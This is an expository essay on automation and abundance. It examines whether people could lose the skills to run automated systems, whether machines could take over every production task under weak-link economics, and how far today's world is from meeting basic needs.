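Moreover, Bellamy's citizens have to work. Someone who must take a job may well prefer ten hours in the sewers to thirty in the library, but they would have much less reason to choose the sewers if they could turn down both. In the novel, new recruits spend their first three years as common labourers, and anyone able to work who keeps refusing is put in solitary confinement on bread and water until they agree to work.

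Short shifts could still help in a freer society, because people can put up with dull or dirty work for an hour more easily than for a day. If 160 of the town's 4,000 adults each gave one hour a week, they would cover the shortfall. This could work well for washing dishes or picking up litter, which people can learn in a few minutes.

Skilled work is harder to divide among many people. If everyone who repairs sewers needs 50 hours of training and practice a year, four full-time workers need 200 hours between them, while 160 volunteers who each do an hour of repairs a week need 8,000, almost as many as they spend on repairs. The volunteers would also have less experience to draw on when something unusual went wrong. The town would still need at least a few people who knew the whole system, and they would have to spend much more than an hour a week on it.

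## The view that people would lose the ability to run what the machines run

Critics fear that people could lose so many skills to automation that they could no longer feed themselves if the machines stopped. Losing a skill, or never learning it, because a machine does the task is called deskilling. For example, if machines repaired all of a town's sewers, the town would need people who knew the whole system only if the machines stopped. By then, the last sewer workers might have retired without training anyone to replace them.

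### How the argument developed

E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909) describes people who live alone in underground rooms, where a single Machine supplies their food, air, music and conversation. They spend much of their time giving short lectures and exchanging ideas, much as the popular claim about passion predicts. The Machine's builders left full directions, and their successors each learned a part, but nobody understands the whole. When the music develops a fault, people complain to the committee for the Mending Apparatus and then get used to the noise. Later their beds stop appearing, and the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. By then the authorities have abolished the respirators people wore to visit the surface. When the Machine finally stops, everyone underground dies, and only outcasts on the surface survive.

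In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a milder version of the problem in factories and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave an operator to watch the machine and take over if it fails. But an operator who only watches gets out of practice. A skilled operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an unskilled one keeps overshooting and correcting. Taking over also demands more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

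Bainbridge also worried about later generations of operators. The first people to supervise an automated plant had often run it by hand, but their successors would never have done so. Written procedures can't replace that experience because they can't cover every fault. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the most spending on training. The owners of those systems have the least obvious reason to pay for it.

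In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, discussed a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others. Joy called the attacks murderous, and one of them gravely injured a friend of his, but he saw some merit in the passage's reasoning. Kaczynski thought people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until the decisions needed to keep society running were too complex for humans to make. Switching the machines off would then "amount to suicide". He did not expect people to hand over power deliberately or machines to seize it.

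In Forster's story people die because the Machine stops, but Kaczynski's argument applies even if the machines never fail. People who can't do without a system can't reject its decisions or bargain with whoever controls it. For example, a town could refuse a bad contract with the company that supplies its waterworks software if it could run the waterworks by hand for a year, but otherwise it would probably have to sign.

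In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell estimates that the more than 100 billion people who have ever lived spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching, or roughly ten years each. Until now, civilisation could continue only if each generation taught the next, because written knowledge had no effect until somebody learned it. Machines that can apply knowledge by themselves would remove the practical reason to teach it, and Russell thinks this would be very hard to reverse. He adds that the machines might advise people to keep their skills, and that people might overrule them.

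### The premises

These writers' points combine into an argument with five premises:

1. Skills that people don't use decay, and people stop teaching them.
2. Automated systems grow beyond what unaided people can manage.
3. Population and living standards come to rest on those systems.
4. The machines could stop.
5. Relearning the skills takes longer than stocks of food and other necessities last.

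If all five hold, the result is irrecoverable dependence, meaning people rely on a system they could not replace or restore before its loss caused grave harm.

Teaching could stop without anyone deciding to stop it. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how this might happen in a company. Managers see that AI produces good work and hire fewer beginners. Experienced staff still check the results, so the company seems as capable as before, but fewer people are learning the trade. Managers may notice the loss only when something unusual breaks and nobody knows why. Rohde draws mainly on research about software and offers no new data, so the paper explains how teaching could dwindle but doesn't measure how fast.

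Suppose a trade has 1,000 experts, loses 4% of them a year and trains nobody. Half are left after 17 years and about 29% after 30 (0.96³⁰ ≈ 0.29). This may overestimate how many remain in later years, because losing a constant percentage never takes the number to zero. If everyone instead works for exactly 40 years and the trade starts with equal numbers at every stage of a career, a quarter remain after 30 years, all within a decade of retirement, and nobody remains after 40. However, at the 4% loss rate, the trade would need only 40 new experts a year to stay at 1,000.

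Either lost skills or excessive complexity could be enough to stop people running a system. If a power grid has to balance millions of batteries and solar panels every second, no engineer could run it by telephone, however well trained. Even a simple pump would be hard to run if everyone had forgotten how. Going back to older methods might not work either, because the world's farms fed about a billion people in 1800 and there are now more than eight billion.

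The last premise compares how long food stores would last with how long training would take. Stored grain covers only a few months of what the world eats, while training an engineer takes years. Suppose a country has four months of food stored and needs four years to train enough people to restart its farms and factories. If production stops completely, the food runs out 44 months too soon. If people can keep half of production going by hand, the food lasts eight months. To make it last four years without rationing, they would have to keep about 92% of production going. Bigger stores would help, but the country's survival would depend much more on how much people could still produce when the machines stopped.

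### Ordinary and irrecoverable dependence

Most dependence is much less dangerous. Someone who can't bake depends on bakers, but if one bakery closes they can go to another or eat rice. Drivers who can't find their way without a phone will be late if it breaks. Hardly anybody today can shoe a horse, but this does little harm because few people still depend on horses. Losing a skill does grave harm only if people still need what it provided and have no other way to get it in time.

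Even dependence on a vital system can be ordinary. A hospital could lose patients within minutes of a power cut, but with a generator that starts in ten seconds, it can wait for engineers to repair the grid. A society can likewise keep spare parts, a second system or trained people to restore a service sooner, and stocks to let it wait longer. A critic therefore has to show that restoring a particular system would take longer than people could survive without it, which a long list of lost skills doesn't do.

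### The enrichment paradox

In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026), three engineers at Kyungpook National University in South Korea, turned part of the argument into a mathematical model. Write *H* for human capability, from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence), *D* for the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, and *K* for the AI's capability on the same scale as *H*. If everyone delegates alike, the two equations are:

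d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

d*D*/d*t* = *D*(1 − *D*)[γ(*K* − *H*) + δ*D*]

The first part of the upper equation describes learning. It contains 1 − *D* because people learn only from the tasks they still do themselves. They learn slowly when they have little skill to build on or almost nothing left to learn. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets them relearn a lost skill from scratch, for example from books. The second part describes forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. In the lower equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others are delegating too. The constants α, β, γ and δ set the speeds of learning, forgetting, adopting a better tool and copying other people.

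When *K* is below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes. People either keep full capability and delegate nothing, or lose all capability and delegate everything. The outcome depends on where they start. As the AI improves, the tipping point between the two moves closer to full capability, and once *K* reaches 1, only complete dependence is stable. Park and colleagues call this a paradox because a better tool leaves its users worse off without it. They borrowed the name from ecology, where a richer food supply for prey can destabilise the populations of both predators and prey.

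Their headline threshold is lower, at about 0.85, and comes from simulations of 100 people with random variation. Average capability ended at 0.59 when *K* was 0.85, at 0.16 when it was 0.90 and at 0.05 when it was 0.95. The researchers attribute the difference between the simulations and the equations to chance fluctuations that push people past the tipping point early. The starting conditions probably matter too. The simulated people began with a capability of about 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 was already better than they were. In the equations, people who start at 0.95 and delegate almost nothing stay close to full capability for every *K* below 1.

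The researchers put GPT-4 at 0.86 in 2023, based on four exams and benchmarks. That was already past their threshold, though they treat such scores as upper bounds. Passing a medical exam is also very different from running a hospital.

Recovery is slow in the model because skill is needed to build skill. Set α and β both at 0.05. If people delegate everything, they lose half of their capability in about 14 units of time. If they start from nothing and then do every task themselves, the same 14 units bring back only about 1%. With *D* at zero, the time they need to get from nothing to half of full capability is:

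*t* = ln[(0.5 + ε) / 0.5ε] / [α(1 + ε)] ≈ 92

The paper also gives two other figures. The one in the supplement is about 2,000 units, which equals 1/(αε), the time that complete recovery would take if learning never sped up. The one in the main text is 77.8, which is almost exactly what the equation gives if people start with 1% capability instead of none. The difference matters because Park and colleagues warn that a society that delegates for a decade could need centuries to recover. The 92 units would be about a lifetime if a unit is a year, and less than eight years if it is a month. Neither length supports "centuries", though both would be too long to wait for food.

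In the model, very reliable AI could also make people more vulnerable, because each failure forces everyone to do the task themselves and so gives them some practice. With *K* at 0.9, average capability ended at 0.127 if the AI never failed and at 0.346 if it was unavailable a quarter of the time. The lost skill becomes a danger when AI is reliable enough for people to stop practising but will still fail one day. An AI that never failed would do no harm in this way, since nobody would need the skill.

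Planned practice has a similar effect without the surprise. One day in five without AI raised capability from 0.159 to 0.305. The researchers correctly describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but it is still less than a third of full competence. People needed two days in five without AI to keep slightly more than half.

Much of this is assumed rather than measured. Park and colleagues chose the forgetting rates to match one observed decline in each of four fields, including navigation and aviation, and many other equations could match a single number equally well. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet access as a proxy for delegation, but they accept that this can't show why the scores changed. Nobody has observed the threshold or the slow recovery, and Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis.

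They also argue that calculators are safe because their scope is narrow, whereas AI can replace many skills at once. That is plausible, but scope is a setting in the simulations and appears in neither of the model's equations. A more basic limitation is that the model's results are about average capability. A country doesn't need its average citizen to be able to restart a power station, as long as a few hundred people can.

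### Electricity, AI teachers and separate machines

People have depended on writing for thousands of years and on electricity for more than a century. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who warns that writing will weaken people's memories. The king was probably right, since few people today can recite an epic, but readers gained much more than they lost. Losing an old skill may likewise free people to learn a more valuable one.

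Writing is a poor precedent, however, because a text is useless without a reader who understands it, so people still had to learn. Park and colleagues added a second skill to their model to test whether people could move to other skills. In the model, people benefited from moving to the second skill while AI was good only at the first, but they lost both skills once AI was good at both.

Electricity is a closer and less comforting comparison. A large city couldn't survive for long without it, so people already rely on machines for their lives. This dependence rarely becomes a crisis because thousands of engineers know how to repair and restart a grid, usually within hours or days. Under full automation, machines would do those engineers' jobs.

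AI could also help people keep their knowledge by documenting how every pump works and teaching anyone who wanted to learn. In the model this means a larger ε, and raising ε from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts the recovery time from 77.8 units to 28. But Forster's characters had full directions too, and Bainbridge points out that people who learn theory without practice understand and remember little of it. An AI teacher also couldn't help if it ran on the system that had failed. Running it on separate computers with their own power supply would avoid this, but its students would still have to learn before the food ran out.

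Another reply is that a real economy has many machines, which are unlikely to all stop at once. This depends on whether their failures are independent. Suppose ten systems each have a 1% chance a year of a long stoppage. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten stop in the same year is one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten would stop only because of a fault in software they share, the chance is 1%. Shared software, chips, networks and electricity could therefore make a general stoppage far more likely than it would be if the machines failed independently.

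One stoppage may also be enough to limit total output, because some tasks are weak links. Output can't rise above what they allow, however well everything else works. If all ten systems do such tasks and fail independently, the chance that at least one stops in a given year is about 9.6%. If only one stopped, the other nine could help people repair it, an advantage Forster's characters lacked. Keeping systems separate is therefore a good defence against a general collapse. It does less to address Kaczynski's worry, because people who can't live without ten separate systems still can't switch them all off.

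### Skills that few people practise for fun

Many old skills would survive as hobbies. People already sail, forge knives and grow vegetables for pleasure, and the gardeners in Musk's comparison would be very useful after a collapse. Some people also enjoy running machines. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

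Emergency skills are harder to enjoy practising. Someone who learns to restart a water plant by hand has to repeat the same drill for years and hope never to need it. The machine runs the plant better than they could, and a successful drill doesn't visibly help anyone. Bainbridge thought that a job with great responsibility but almost nothing to do was one of the worst kinds. People who do only what they enjoy might try such a drill once out of curiosity and not return to it.

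Keeping these skills could take little time. Suppose a country with six million adults needs 20,000 people who can run essential services by hand, and each of them practises for 200 hours a year. That comes to four million hours a year, or 40 minutes per adult. A country rich enough to automate everything else could easily pay for this or organise a rota. But the drills would be residual work, meaning necessary tasks that people still have to do, since a machine can't practise for them. Most participants would probably do them for pay or out of duty. Voters would also have to keep supporting the drills through decades in which nothing failed and they seemed increasingly pointless.

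## Whether machines could do every task that production needs

The danger of lost skills is greatest under full automation, when machines also build and repair each other. Whether an economy could reach that point depends on physical things as well as software.

To make a washing machine, miners dig up iron and copper ore, smelters refine it, and factories turn the metal into drums and motors. Lorries take the finished machine to a home, where somebody carries it up the stairs and, years later, somebody else replaces the pump. The excavators, furnaces and lorries wear out too. To make, deliver and repair washing machines without human labour, an economy would need machines for all of these tasks, and more machines to build and mend those.

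Even if machines did every task, production would still use energy, materials and land. Smelting a kilogram of aluminium takes about 14 kilowatt-hours of electricity. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs $1.40 even if nobody works at the smelter. Many copper mines dig ore that is less than 1% copper, so each kilogram of metal requires digging more than 100 kilograms of rock. Robots could make energy cheaper by building solar farms without wages, but the farms would still take up land and use glass, silicon and copper.

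Repair may be one of the last tasks to be automated, since faults differ and often occur in awkward places. But it need not occupy many people. If the world had a billion robots and each needed 20 hours of repair by people a year, ten million full-time mechanics could maintain them all, which is fewer than one in 300 of the world's workers.

### Machines that copy themselves

Engineers use "closure" to mean the share of an automated system's parts and processes that the system can supply itself. In 1980 a NASA summer study, later published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, designed a factory that would copy itself on the Moon. A seed of about 100 tonnes would mine lunar soil, refine it, make parts and assemble a second factory in about a year. The team asked whether the factory could make every kind of part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough.

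The team thought such a factory could reach 90% to 96% closure. Rockets would bring the rest from Earth, mainly light parts that are hard to make, such as microchips and ball bearings. The team called these "vitamin parts". At 96% closure by weight, a 100-tonne copy needs 4 tonnes of vitamin parts, so each imported tonne is enough for 25 tonnes of factory.

The missing 4% can still limit how fast the system grows. If every factory copies itself once a year and imports are unlimited, one factory becomes 1,024 after ten years. If rockets can bring only 40 tonnes of parts a year, enough for ten copies, there are 76 factories after ten years.

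On Earth, the much more modest RepRap project set out to develop a 3D printer that could print its own parts. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, started it in 2005. In 2008 the first model printed about half the parts for a copy, not counting nuts, bolts and washers. The printed parts were plastic and fairly easy to make. The builders bought the motors, metal rods and electronics, and a person assembled the copy.

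Whether a production system can make all its own machines depends on what one counts as part of the system. The world economy already does so, but with the work of billions of people. For post-scarcity, the most useful measure is how many hours of human work each new machine takes, including the hours in mines and chip factories. A robot that assembles other robots saves little labour if people still make most of the components.

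### Why the scarcest task limits output

A factory with 96% of its parts may not work. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, production requires many tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. For example, a builder with ten times as many bricks but the same number of electricians can't build ten times as many houses.

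Economists call such tasks complements. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one task can stand in for another. It is roughly the percentage by which producers shift towards a task when it becomes 1% cheaper relative to the others. When the elasticity is below one, any task can be a weak link, and output stays finite even if some tasks are done in unlimited amounts. In his talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed.

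His essay of the same name, which appeared in Chinese as *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), illustrates the idea with two tasks, one easy to automate and one hard. At an elasticity of one half, output *Y* depends on the amounts of the two tasks as follows:

1/*Y* = 1/*X*(easy) + 1/*X*(hard)

If the amounts of the easy and hard tasks are both 2, output is 1. If machines then do an unlimited amount of the easy task, output rises only to 2, because the amount of the hard task hasn't changed.

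The same result follows from costs. Suppose a firm builds houses one at a time, and each takes 100 days. If software makes two days of planning instant, a house takes 98 days and the firm builds about 2% more. At an elasticity of one half, the model works the same way, with shares of cost in place of days. When tasks that account for a share *s* of all costs become free and unlimited, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*).

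Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so an infinite supply of it would add about 2% to output. If tasks that account for half of all costs became free, output would double, and if 99% became free, it would rise a hundredfold. Going from 98% to 99% would also double output, from 50 times its original level to 100 times.

For any elasticity σ below one, the multiplier is:

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

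| Share of costs freed | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Small differences in the elasticity therefore matter a lot. Jones and Tonetti used 0.3 in the March 2026 version of their paper. The economist Timothy Taylor (Conversable Economist, 2026) reports a later example from Jones in which automating half of all inputs adds 19%. The formula gives that figure when the elasticity is 0.2.

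The formula also assumes that the other tasks stay as they were, so people whose tasks become free don't move to them. If these people could all move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, then at an elasticity of one half, making tasks that account for half of all costs free would quadruple output instead of doubling it. Jones and Tonetti's growth simulations do let workers move this way.

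Weak links are less of an obstacle for someone who wants more free time rather than more goods. If machines take over tasks that used to fill half of all working hours, people can produce as much as before in half the time. The cap that weak links place on output matters if existing output is not enough for everyone or if people keep wanting more. Either way, somebody must still do the work that machines have not taken over.

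### Whether tasks really are complements

Jones and Tonetti give two kinds of evidence for a low elasticity. One review of research on how easily firms swap machines for workers found an average elasticity of 0.3, and recent studies have found values between 0.4 and 0.7. These estimates include cases where a firm automates a task that people used to do, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower still.

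The other evidence, which Patel mentioned, is that computing's share of the economy has shrunk even as transistors have multiplied. The share of American business income that goes to owners of computing equipment rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. If firms could easily have substituted computing for other tasks, they should have spent a growing share on it as it became cheaper.

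This is good evidence about computers that people had to operate. Jones notes that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but an economist still has to decide which matrix to invert. An AI system that also chose the matrix would take over that task too, and the old figures don't show how soon AI will take over such tasks across the economy.

### What automation contributed in the past

To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far each was automated in different years. The estimated automated share for American private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate, the 19% left in 2023 would take about 40 years to halve.

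In the model, a firm automates a task as soon as a machine can do it as cheaply as a worker, so the gain comes only afterwards, as the machine keeps improving. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs.

They then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. Productivity growth in American business between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87% lower. (Productivity here means output beyond what extra labour and capital explain.) Machines would have become extremely good at the tasks they already did in 1950, but people would have kept doing the other two thirds at nearly the same pace as before.

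The 87% estimate is very uncertain. It falls to 57% at an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134% at 0.5, which would mean that productivity had fallen. It also depends heavily on the AI tool's estimates, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". If tasks were automated only half as fast as the tool reported, the estimated advantage of machines over people would drop from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and they give no figure for lost growth in that case. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February 2026, puts automation's contribution to past growth at only around half. The general conclusion that growth depended on machines taking over more tasks is more certain than any of these percentages.

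### What the model forecasts

Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future combine weak links with a feedback loop in which automation raises output, the extra output funds more research, and the resulting ideas make more automation possible. If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, annual growth in income per person rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, incomes would be 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%.

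In a second scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some necessary tasks always need people. No real economy could have infinite income. The model leaves out limits on land, ore and energy, so its result is better read as a sign that something other than labour would become the limit on income.

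A rough formula for the feedback shows how much depends on the speed of automation. Let *x* be the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get 0.5% better at their own tasks each year and that total output starts out growing by 3%, including population growth. The strength of the feedback, Φ, is then approximately:

Φ ≈ (0.5 + *x*/(1 − σ)) / 3

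This applies if human tasks dwindle but never quite disappear. Growth accelerates without limit when Φ is above one. With σ at 0.3, that happens once *x* exceeds 1.75%. The historical estimate for American business is 1.7%, just below that threshold, but near the threshold the acceleration takes many decades. The rate for the computer industry is about 4%, which gives a Φ of about 2.

The forecasts have also changed between versions. Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 version forecast output 19% above trend in 2060, while the March version forecast 13%. Jones's slides from May raised the fast scenario to 13% growth by 2040. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued another version, *Past Automation and Future AI*, on 23 November 2026. The changes so far have been small compared with the gap between the slow and fast scenarios.

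### The case that the model understates AI

Many forecasters in the AI industry expect growth far above 2.5%. Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* discusses growth of 20% to 30% a year and cites a colleague's estimate that AI had about an even chance of causing such growth by 2050.

The blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 and attributes nearly all the disagreement with Jones to when robots will be able to do general labour as well as a typical person. The blogger predicts this for about 2030, whereas the slow scenario implies the 2040s or later. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If robots could do whichever of these tasks growth requires, the elasticity between human and automated tasks would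 no longer matter. The remaining weak links would be things like energy.

Such robots would also help build more robots. AI could design them, run the factories and learn from each generation, which would raise closure measured in human hours. Jones describes much the same sequence in his essay and thinks it is possible, though it might take half a century.

The case for 2030 relies heavily on how fast AI has improved at other work. Jones cites tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of the software tasks AI can complete half the time, where length is the time a person would need. That length rose from about nine seconds in 2020 to 11 minutes in June 2024 and 12 hours by the middle of 2026. Bayesian Investor assumes that physical tasks will follow the same pattern, and argues that hardware, not software, is now the main constraint on robots. That may be right, but robots also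 have to be built, powered and repaired, and software can double its abilities in a few months without a matching increase in the number of good robot hands.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the model for having a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task in fixed proportions. In reality, the more a bottleneck costs, the more people will pay to remove it. If a shortage of electricians held up the whole economy, every robot company would want to automate wiring. Farboodi, Koh and Xia give this some formal support in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026). In their model, when tasks can't easily replace each other, investment flows towards the tasks for which machines have the least data, and automation keeps spreading.

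But firms have always had this incentive. Jones and Tonetti assume that firms tend to automate tasks with high labour costs first, so the 1.7% a year already reflects plenty of effort aimed at bottlenecks. The objection is strongest if AI makes that effort much more productive than before.

Coey suspects that it will. The model assumes that new ideas become harder to find at the same rate as before AI, and it doesn't separate ideas about AI from any others, so it can't represent AI that improves itself faster than the rest of technology advances. In *GATE* (2025), a different model of AI automation, more computing power and better algorithms steadily expand the set of tasks that AI can do. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model, in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Neither of these two models shows that automation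 *will* be that fast, and Coey admits that proposing such extensions is much easier than building them.

### Why economists still expect a slower change

Jones is cautious mainly because electricity, engines, computers and the internet all transformed working life without moving American growth far from 2% a year for long. Perhaps each arrived just in time to stop growth from slowing. New technologies also take decades to spread. Factories got the full benefit of electric motors only after reorganising production around them. Driverless cars completed a desert race in 2005, and more than twenty years later they are still spreading.

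Jones also cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Radiologists do more than read scans, and automating part of the job made the rest more valuable.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are exploding but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Such growth would require automation to spread quickly through the whole economy and to speed up research enormously. People would have to keep spending heavily on automated goods. There would also have to be buyers for the output, no shortage of physical inputs holding production back, and not too much destruction of output by cyberattacks. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline,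 which is still very fast, since growth of 4.7% doubles income in 15 years.

These economists take AI seriously. Jones, who took leave from Stanford in June 2026 to work for Anthropic, an AI company, thinks growth could eventually exceed 5% a year if machines take over nearly all the weak links, but he argues that this would take time. The historical evidence for such a delay comes from machines that could each do only a narrow range of tasks. The past rate of automation would be a poor guide to the effects of a robot that could learn almost any physical job.

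### Observations that would separate the two sides

Better scores on AI tests may not settle whether machines could do every task that production needs. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI will progress.

A more direct test is how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. If the historical rate continues, people will still do about 17% of the tasks in American business in 2030, compared with 19% in 2023. If Bayesian Investor is right, the share should soon fall far faster. To measure this, researchers would need a fixed list of tasks, including physical ones, and evidence from workplaces instead of a chatbot's estimates.

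Robot factories offer another test. If output grows while the human hours needed per robot fall towards zero, counting mining, components, installation and repair, machines are taking over the whole process. If the hours fall in final assembly but stay high elsewhere, production still depends on people. A robot that assembles a copy of itself from bought components would be impressive, but it would not pass this test if those components still took many human hours to make. RepRap 3D printers have a similar limitation, since they print some of their own parts but need others to be bought.

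Prices would also help to show what limits production. While human labour is the main limit, pay should hold up or rise in the jobs that machines can't do, such as rewiring old buildings. If general-purpose robots become able to do those jobs, pay for them should fall towards the cost of running a robot, and energy, minerals or land should become relatively expensive.

Economic growth will be clear evidence on this question only if it is very fast. Moll has publicly bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year up to 2033, so a single year above that would be strong evidence against the economists' view. Several decades of slow growth would show that weak links matter but not whether they are permanent. In Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, an economy that will one day automate everything follows almost the same path for 75 years as one in which 3% of tasks always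 need people.

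## How far present economies are from abundance

The world is close to abundance by some measures and far from it by others. It already uses more than enough energy to give everyone a decent life, and in 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day, hundreds of millions go hungry, about a quarter of workers still farm, and robots do little outside factories and warehouses.

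### What people have now

The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) puts the number of people in extreme poverty at 811 million. Its poverty line of $3 a day is adjusted for local prices, so it represents what $3 would buy in the United States. The UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* gives 826 million for the same year, so these estimates are not precise to within a few million.

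According to the World Bank's *Poverty*, around 2.3 billion people lived in extreme poverty, on less than $3 a day, in 1990. The number has fallen since, mainly because East and South Asia grew richer, but the share of people in extreme poverty hasn't changed since 2019. If it had kept falling as it did from 2000 to 2013, 243 million fewer people would be extremely poor today. *Extreme Poverty* (Mahler 2026) reports that over half of the world's poor now live in countries where poverty is increasing. Even people above the $3 line can be far from living well, and nearly half of humanity, 3.7 billion people, lives on less than $8.30 a day.

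Hunger is falling slowly. About 645 million people, or 7.8% of the world's population, were undernourished in 2025, down from 8.6% in 2022, according to UN News' *Global hunger declines again but progress remains uneven across regions* (2026). The estimate is uncertain, with a United Nations range of 608 million to 696 million. Nearly one person in three cannot afford a healthy diet, which costs more than bare calories, according to UNICEF's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026).

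The World Bank (2026) also reports that 655 million people have no electricity and two billion cook with polluting fuels such as wood and charcoal. Air pollution in the home kills about three million people a year. SEforALL (2026), an organisation that promotes access to energy, notes that 89 million people gained electricity in 2024, but the number without it fell by only 11.5 million because the population grew.

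The gap is bigger for water. In 2024, 2.1 billion people lacked safely managed drinking water and 3.4 billion lacked safely managed sanitation, according to UNICEF's *1 in 4 people globally still lack access to safe drinking water* (2025). "Safely managed" is a demanding standard, and many of the 2.1 billion have a well or a shared tap, but 106 million drink untreated water from sources such as rivers and lakes.

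Hickel and Sullivan (2024) argue in *How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all?* that poverty lines in dollars can mislead. The World Bank converts incomes to dollars using the prices of everything people buy, including flights and restaurant meals. If flights get cheaper while rice gets more expensive, a poor family can look richer while eating less. Hickel and Sullivan prefer to price a fixed basket of food, clothing, heating and three square metres of housing. The economic historian Robert Allen found that in 2011 such a basket cost $1.74 a day in Zimbabwe and $4.02 in France, even after adjusting for the general level of prices.

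The choice of method matters most for China. By an older World Bank poverty line, 88% of Chinese people were extremely poor in 1981. Measured by the cost of the basket, an average of 5.6% were poor from 1981 to 1990, when the state kept food and housing cheap, and the rate then rose to a peak of 68% during the market reforms. Hickel and Sullivan credit public provision for the low early figure. However, China rationed grain at the time, so some people counted as non-poor may have been unable to buy enough food at the official price.

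### What the world could supply

Some researchers have asked how much energy a decent life requires, rather than how much money. Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues (2020), in *Providing decent living with minimum energy*, started from a list of the things a person needs. For each item *i*, they estimated the amount *a*ᵢ that one person uses in a year and the energy *e*ᵢ that it takes to supply one unit. The energy for a decent life is then:

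*E* = Σ *a*ᵢ*e*ᵢ

A person needs about 2,100 kilocalories of food a day, and growing, processing and delivering each kilocalorie takes about 3 kilojoules. That comes to about 2.3 gigajoules a year. Cooking and refrigeration add another 0.5 gigajoules.

The basket gives a household of four a 60-square-metre home with a cooker, a fridge-freezer and a laptop. Each person gets 50 litres of water a day and four kilograms of new clothes a year, and everyone aged ten or over gets a phone. They can travel between 5,000 and 15,000 kilometres a year, depending on how spread out their country is, mostly by public transport. The total also includes schools, hospitals, roads and data centres.

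All of this takes an average of 15.3 gigajoules per person per year, about as much as a 485-watt appliance running day and night. The requirement ranges from 13 to 18.4 gigajoules by country and is higher in countries that are cold or thinly populated. The whole world would need 149 exajoules a year in 2050 (an exajoule is a billion gigajoules), over 60% less than it uses now, even though its population would be about 30% larger.

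Hickel and Sullivan used an updated version of these estimates and a projected population of 8.5 billion. If everyone had the most efficient technology available, a decent life for all would take 14.7 gigajoules per person a year. That is 125 exajoules in total, or 30% of the 418 exajoules the world used in 2019. With good equipment that is already in wide use, it would take 183 exajoules, or 44%. The materials needed would be 29% to 42% of what the world uses now. The lower figure assumes, among other things, that people eat vegetarian food and switch more than half of their present car journeys to public transport.

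These percentages depend heavily on the basket. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues also calculated the energy needed with larger homes, smaller households, more meat, more flying and less advanced technology. It rose to about 40 gigajoules per person, or 340 exajoules for 8.5 billion people, which is 81% of current use instead of 30%. Even this version is frugal by the standards of rich countries, and the original basket gives each person 15 square metres of living space, less than half the average in Britain.

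Present economies fall far short of a richer standard. Hickel and Sullivan describe a calculation based on Denmark's average household income of $55 per person per day. Raising every poorer country to that average would require the world to produce at least four times as much as it does today. They reject this approach, partly because rich countries produce many things that do little for anyone's welfare, such as private jets and clothes that soon wear out. But voters might not accept a definition of "enough" that leaves them with a third of their present living space.

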